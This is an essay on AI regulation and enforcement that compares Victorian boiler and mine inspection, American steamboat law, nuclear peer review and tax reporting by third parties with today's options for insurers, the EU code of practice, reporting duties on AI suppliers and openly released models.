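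The factory inspectors had no authority over boilers. After a fatal explosion, a coroner held an inquest, but the jurors rarely understood engineering and nearly always ruled the death an accident.

In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn set up an association in Manchester to inspect its members' boilers. He wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". He sent 635 invitations, and 271 steam users joined. They paid £2 to enter and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. The association's inspectors wrote a report after each visit, but members could ignore it.

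At first the association refused to insure boilers because its committee thought insurance would make owners careless. Companies that sold insurance and inspection together took much of its business, so in 1864 it began to accept financial liability when a boiler it had inspected exploded.

Insurers did not always inspect the boilers they covered, though. Many owners bought a nominal policy, for perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and insurers sometimes thought such a small risk was not worth a visit. An inspection cost far more than it was likely to save in claims on such a policy. Britain had at least 100,000 boilers in 1870 and about 48 recorded explosions a year in the 1860s, so a boiler's chance of exploding in a year was about 1 in 2,000. The expected claim on a £100 policy was therefore about one shilling a year, while the Manchester association charged 30 shillings for a year's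 inspections. An insurer that considered only claims would have needed to cover about £3,000 per boiler before inspection paid for itself, even if inspection prevented every explosion.

An explosion at Batley, Yorkshire, did about £3,000 of damage and killed 16 people. Employers rarely had to compensate the injured or the families of the dead, so the insurer's calculation left out the worst of the harm.

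By 1870, private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the country's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. Most of the firms that paid for inspection already kept their boilers in good order. Preventing every explosion among the inspected boilers would have cut the national total by at most a fifth, and by less if those boilers were already safer than average.

The inspectors also could not condemn a dangerous boiler. Charles Thompson, chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company, told a parliamentary committee that his firm could only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of rejected boilers that stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Other clients would not stop production for a full examination, so the inspector either examined only the outside of the boiler or gave up the client.

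### How self-inspection delayed the law

MPs introduced bills for compulsory government inspection of boilers in 1869 and 1870. Neither was debated, and insurers went to London to lobby against the first. A parliamentary committee then studied the question. Four of its members were cotton spinners, and its chairman, John Hick, also sat on the Manchester association's committee. The parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible once an official had approved their boilers. It preferred to make owners prove that the cause of an explosion was beyond their control, but Parliament did not enact that.

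In 1882, Parliament finally passed a bill sponsored by Hugh Mason, who had succeeded Fairbairn as the association's president. Owners now had to report explosions to the Board of Trade, a government department, which could hold an inquiry. The Act did not require boiler inspections or the test that trade unions wanted people in charge of boilers to pass.

Explosions were already falling by then. There were 52 in 1878, 36 in 1881, and between 37 and 42 in each of the next four years. Deaths did fall, from 40 in 1881 to 24 in 1884 and 33 in 1885, but figures this small vary a lot by chance. Compulsory reporting may also have revealed some explosions that owners would earlier have kept quiet, which would hide a real improvement.

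Bartrip lists several possible reasons for the longer decline from the 1870s. Makers replaced wrought iron with stronger mild steel and drilled and riveted the plates by machine. Private inspection, better medical care, more skilled workers and an 1880 law that made employers liable for more injuries may also have helped. Nobody has separated these effects. The improvements in manufacture seem the most likely main cause, because they reached every buyer of a new boiler, including owners who never paid for an inspection.

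Bartrip concludes that the association's inspection service almost certainly delayed government intervention. An AI industry body could do the same. If the most careful firms join and have few incidents, legislators may take their record as proof that the industry does not need inspectors, even though it doesn't cover the firms that stayed out.

### Compulsory inspection of American steamboats

The United States made boiler inspection compulsory on steamboats in 1838, a few months after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed about 150 people at Cincinnati. The requirement worked poorly for its first three decades, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the *Washington University Law Review*. Local judges chose the inspectors, who had to check that boilers were safe under a law that didn't define "safe". Inspectors could not have a financial interest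 in making steamboats, but most people who understood boilers had one, so judges appointed some inspectors with doubtful qualifications.

The law also required "suitable" lifeboats. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* was wrecked near New York while racing a rival, and at least 70 people died. It had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers, and an inspector had presumably approved them. The next month Congress passed a stricter law that listed permitted materials, required inspectors to test boilers under water pressure and made pilots and engineers obtain licences.

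Enforcement remained local, and in 1865 a badly patched boiler exploded on the *Sultana*, a grossly overloaded Mississippi steamboat. More than 1,700 people died. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service with uniform qualifications for its staff.

Britain's boiler inspectors were competent but could not issue orders, while inspectors in the United States had legal power but no common standard. The death tolls don't show which country chose better, because steamboats and factory boilers differed too much. But AI authorities could easily repeat the American mistake, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for, or own shares in, the companies that develop them.

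### What insurers can check about AI

American insurers are currently more interested in avoiding AI risks than in inspecting them. In August, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers were preparing to exclude AI from their policies. By November, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, these exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability insurance, and most affected companies had not checked their cover.

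Other policies do not mention AI at all, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to a think-tank report (described in Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Some British insurers have begun to state explicitly that they cover AI, and Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* contrasts them with American insurers. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

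An insurer has reason to check how a client uses AI only if its policy covers AI and claims are likely and large. If one deployer in 1,000 faced a claim each year as large as iTutorGroup's $365,000 settlement with rejected applicants, the expected claim would be $365 per deployer, about a tenth of the $3,400 that OSHA spent on an inspection. At that rate, the insurer would probably send a questionnaire instead of an inspector. The chance of a claim would have to be nearly 1 in 100 before a yearly inspection could pay for itself, but rejected applicants seldom learn enough to sue.

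Insurers also lack the records they would need to set prices. Erin Kenneally said on a podcast, described in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. She has a commercial interest, because her company wants to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, but the spread of exclusions supports her claim.

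A legislature could make insurance compulsory for certain deployers, as union-backed bills tried to do for boiler owners in the 1880s. This would bring in careless firms that would never volunteer, and the insurers' records would identify them to the authority. But compulsory insurance would improve behaviour only if people harmed by the software could win compensation. A policy that also covered fines would weaken the deterrent, because the insurer would pay instead of the violator.

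For frontier developers, the problem is that losses could exceed what an insurer can pay. An insurer that could pay at most $1 billion would lose the same amount in a $1 billion accident and a $100 billion one, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. It might still demand good security against ordinary theft and hacking, where it can learn from past claims.

### When leading firms want strict rules

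In 1977 the economist Howard Marvel argued that owners of large steam-powered mills gained from the Factory Act of 1833. A water mill stood idle when the river was too low or too high, and its owner made up the time by working longer on other days. The Act limited children's hours, which made that harder. Steam mills ran more regularly, so they lost less. If water mills then produced less yarn, steam mills could sell theirs at a higher price.

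Marvel's argument helps explain why some manufacturers accepted regulation that others fought. It does not show that those manufacturers controlled the regulation. Many large owners opposed the inspectors on other matters, such as fencing machinery, which cost steam mills money too. Nor does the argument show that the law failed to protect children, since a rule can benefit both the public and the firm that asks for it.

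Modern rules can favour large firms because much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a firm's size. A safety programme that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The smaller company may have to leave the market even if its product is just as safe.

### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

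Leading firms can also police their industry directly. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, examine and rate each plant about every two years. The institute keeps the ratings from the public but shows the operators' chief executives how their plants compare with others. Poor performance can also raise an operator's insurance premiums.

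Every operator of a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The political scientist Joseph Rees described their motive in the title of his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. Another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so well-run companies had a strong reason to worry about badly run ones.

The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the plant's owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and senior executives left. Pressure from other firms became much more effective once a public authority had closed the plant.

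Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few and use similar technology, and a catastrophe at one would probably bring restrictions on all. But most American nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. An engineer from one AI company who inspected a rival's unreleased model would learn valuable secrets, so the rival might reasonably refuse the inspection. The industry could hire permanent inspectors instead, but it would have to pay them enough to keep them from moving to a member company.

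The nuclear model is a poor fit for deployers. A bank does not expect the public to turn against its hiring software because a warehouse company misused a different program, so it has little reason to pay for inspections of that company.

### The EU code of practice

The EU has given developers a common standard without leaving enforcement to them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, with comments from developers, campaigners and academics. The Commission published the code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models.

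Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers whether they sign or not. Signing gives a developer an accepted way to show compliance, while one that refuses must persuade the AI Office by other means. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed soon after the code was published. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

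This corrects the main fault of Fairbairn's association, which had no power over owners who did not join. Because there are only about ten developers, the AI Office can also check each one that does not sign. But developers write their own safety frameworks under the code, as they do in California, so the AI Office still has to find out whether a signatory's framework is any good.

An equivalent code would not reach most deployers. A trade association could write one for employers that use hiring software, and the code might explain their duties more clearly than the law does. But the employers most likely to sign would be those that already knew about their duties.

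### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for laws that would bind his own company. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace of progress. The plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one, and would let the government block training or a release, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting.

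Amodei hopes to set off a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts a good practice and its rivals copy it. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators inside the company. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

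David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) had reported a similar accusation from him in September. In October he objected more specifically to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model, a threshold that Sacks argued would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. But he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

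He has a point about the threshold. The *Washington University Law Review* note cites a projection that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million in 2024 and $31 million by 2029. A model trained with a tenth as many operations would then cost roughly $3 million, which many start-ups could afford. The $500 million revenue threshold in California's and New York's laws reduces this problem. It would be fairer to judge Anthropic's motives by whether it would support a similar exemption than by whether it would gain from some version of the bill.

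The proposed wait's effect on competition is harder to predict. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and both must wait 90 days before using each new model in research. The leader stays six months ahead, and the rival cannot catch up by skipping the wait. But the leader may lose more, because its better model would have sped up its research more. If the rule exempted models no stronger than those already on the market, the rival could close the gap.

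Critics disagree about what is wrong with the proposals. Sacks thinks they would let Anthropic restrict its competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replying to Amodei's earlier essay in September, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the company currently in the lead set the terms. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Yet leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Amodei, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Sacks's theory predicts such agreement among the largest companies, but one would also expect it if the danger were real and no company could slow down alone without falling behind.

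### Testing for capture among mine inspectors

Capture can happen while a legislature writes a rule, as Sacks alleges, or later, while officials enforce it. Capture during enforcement leaves evidence in the officials' decisions. Victorian miners accused government mine inspectors of this kind of capture, partly because inspectors needed years of experience as mine managers. After an explosion at Blantyre in 1877 killed at least 207 miners, the MP Alexander Macdonald told a public meeting that inspectors could not protect lives by "dancing in the halls of the rich".

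There is strong evidence that inspectors and coal owners were friendly. They negotiated local safety rules together and met as equals at professional societies that excluded ordinary miners. After one heated negotiation in the early 1860s, relations recovered so well that the inspector received a gold snuff box. Horner's dinners with mill owners raised the same suspicion, but dinners and gifts do not show whether an inspector's decisions changed.

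*'Dancing in the halls of the rich'?* (2023) examines whom the inspectors blamed for fatal underground explosions. Two researchers separately read the annual reports for every second year from 1870 to 1900 and classified each explosion by whether the inspector blamed managers, supervisors, workers or several of them. They then compared their classifications and settled the differences.

| Type of explosion | Management at least partly to blame, all cases | The same, leaving out cases with no clear blame |
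|---|---|---|
| Gas or coal dust | 33% | 51% |
| Gas or coal dust, at least ten deaths | 68% | 84% |
| Blasting accidents | 4% | 7% |

The inspectors did not protect managers after large disasters. The study concludes that any bias was limited to smaller explosions, where it was easier to blame a single worker. Blasting accidents usually killed one person, and many resulted from a miner's mistake, but exhaustion and dangerous explosives also contributed.

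A less comforting possibility is that inspectors favoured managers only when nobody was watching, which would have produced similar figures. Newspapers and MPs followed the large disasters closely, so an inspector who excused a manager risked exposure, but hardly anyone outside the pit noticed a single death. The study cannot settle whether inspectors were biased in this way, because nobody has an independent record of who was at fault. It also measures what inspectors wrote after an explosion, not how often they went underground before one.

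An AI authority could design a better test in advance. It could assign cases to officials at random, then compare how often former industry employees and other officials found violations. With 100 cases in each group, a gap of about 14 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Frontier developers would produce too few cases for this, so for them the authority could give a second team the same evidence with the company's name removed, although an expert might still recognise the model.

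### Income that employers report

Suppliers can tell the authority what their customers do, which is simpler than judging or inspecting anyone. Tax offices have long used this method. Employers report each worker's pay and banks report each saver's interest, so the tax office can compare these figures with the person's own return.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested how well it works in Denmark, with a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

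The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Evasion was modest overall because third parties reported most income. The earlier audits and the threatening letters changed how much self-reported income people declared, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because there was little cheating left to deter.

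Third-party reporting brings both p and q in the expected penalty close to 100% for one type of violation, leaving a salary off a tax return. The tax office's computer checks every return and detects the omission immediately. A fairly small penalty is then enough to deter it, and human auditors can concentrate on income that nobody else reports.

The experiment assigned audits and letters at random, but not the type of income. Some people may choose self-employment partly because the income is easier to hide, so the comparison between the two types is less certain than the effect of the letters. Still, people who received the same letters changed what they reported for one type of income and not the other, which suggests that the opportunity to cheat mattered more than how honest they were.

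### What AI suppliers can see

Each kind of AI supplier sees a different part of what a deployer does.

| Supplier | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor of hiring software | Which employers use the scoring function, their settings, and the scores | Whether recruiters rely on the scores, and what else they consider |
| Model developer that sells access online | The account holder, the requests and the replies, unless the contract forbids keeping them | What the customer does with the reply |
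| Cloud firm | Who rents the computers, for how long and how many | Which program runs on them, if the customer keeps it private |

The vendor is the closest equivalent to an employer that reports wages. A law could require it to file a yearly return for each customer, stating the number of applicants scored, the functions in use and the date of the last bias audit. If 50 vendors supplied most of 50,000 deployers, the hypothetical agency, with 1,000 inspections a year, could visit each vendor 20 times, or visit each once to check its returns and keep 950 inspections for deployers.

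A wage report works partly because the employer already keeps the figures and has its own tax reasons to declare what it pays. A vendor also keeps records for invoicing, but it gains nothing from exposing a customer and might lose that customer's business. The authority would therefore have to check a sample of vendors' returns against what it found at the deployers.

A design duty would depend less on the vendor's honesty. The law could require hiring software to send applicants the legal notice and keep a log by default, and to stop scoring when the yearly audit expires. One change to a program would then reach every employer that used it, including those that had never heard of the law. The change would make the product safer whether or not its owner was careful, as stronger steel probably did for boilers. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already partly takes this approach by requiring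 developers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging and give deployers instructions.

### What suppliers would refuse to police

A duty to cut off customers that break the law is much harder to enforce than a duty to report or to change a design. If a vendor has 1,000 customers that each pay $10,000 a year, and 30% of them break the law, expelling them would lose the vendor $3 million a year, and many of those customers would move to a competitor. The vendor would comply only if it expected to lose more than that by keeping them.

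Heavy penalties create the opposite problem. Suppose a small customer brings a supplier $500 of profit a year and has a 1% chance of breaking the law, in which case the supplier would owe $100,000. The expected penalty is $1,000, so the supplier is better off dropping the customer, even though the customer is 99% likely to obey the law. Small charities and start-ups could lose access to software this way, while a large company just as likely to break the law would keep its access because it pays more.

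Suppliers are more willing to act when misuse also threatens them. A model developer has good reason to close the account of someone planning a cyberattack, because the victim and the newspapers may blame its model. But it has little reason to check whether a retailer told job applicants that it was using AI software. To find out, the developer would also have to read customers' requests, and a hospital or law firm may have chosen the service because the developer promised not to read them.

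Cloud firms could help enforce rules on frontier developers, since training an advanced model takes very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months, which a firm renting them out would find hard to overlook. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud firms verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. An employer's hiring program needs so little computing power that such reports would not distinguish it from ordinary office software. The largest cloud firms also develop models or invest in companies that do, so an authority could not rely on them to report on themselves.

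### Why openly released models escape

A developer that sells online access to a model can monitor how customers use it, add safeguards and close accounts. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used or cut off access. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

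Duties on other suppliers would still catch some of this use. A company that builds a hiring tool on a free model and sells it to employers can file returns and keep logs like any other vendor. Firms that run large open models on rented computers still have an account with a cloud firm. These duties would miss deployers that build their own tools and run them on their own machines, and people who deliberately avoid every supplier that might report them.

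A legislature could make developers liable for later misuse of the models they publish. Critics of California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, warned that fear of such liability would stop developers from publishing models. Start-ups and researchers would then lose models that they can study and adapt without a large company's permission. That loss seems too great to justify liability for misuse in an employer's hiring tool, since an authority could mostly address those violations through vendors. The case for liability is stronger for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the developer can't prevent that after it publishes the weights.
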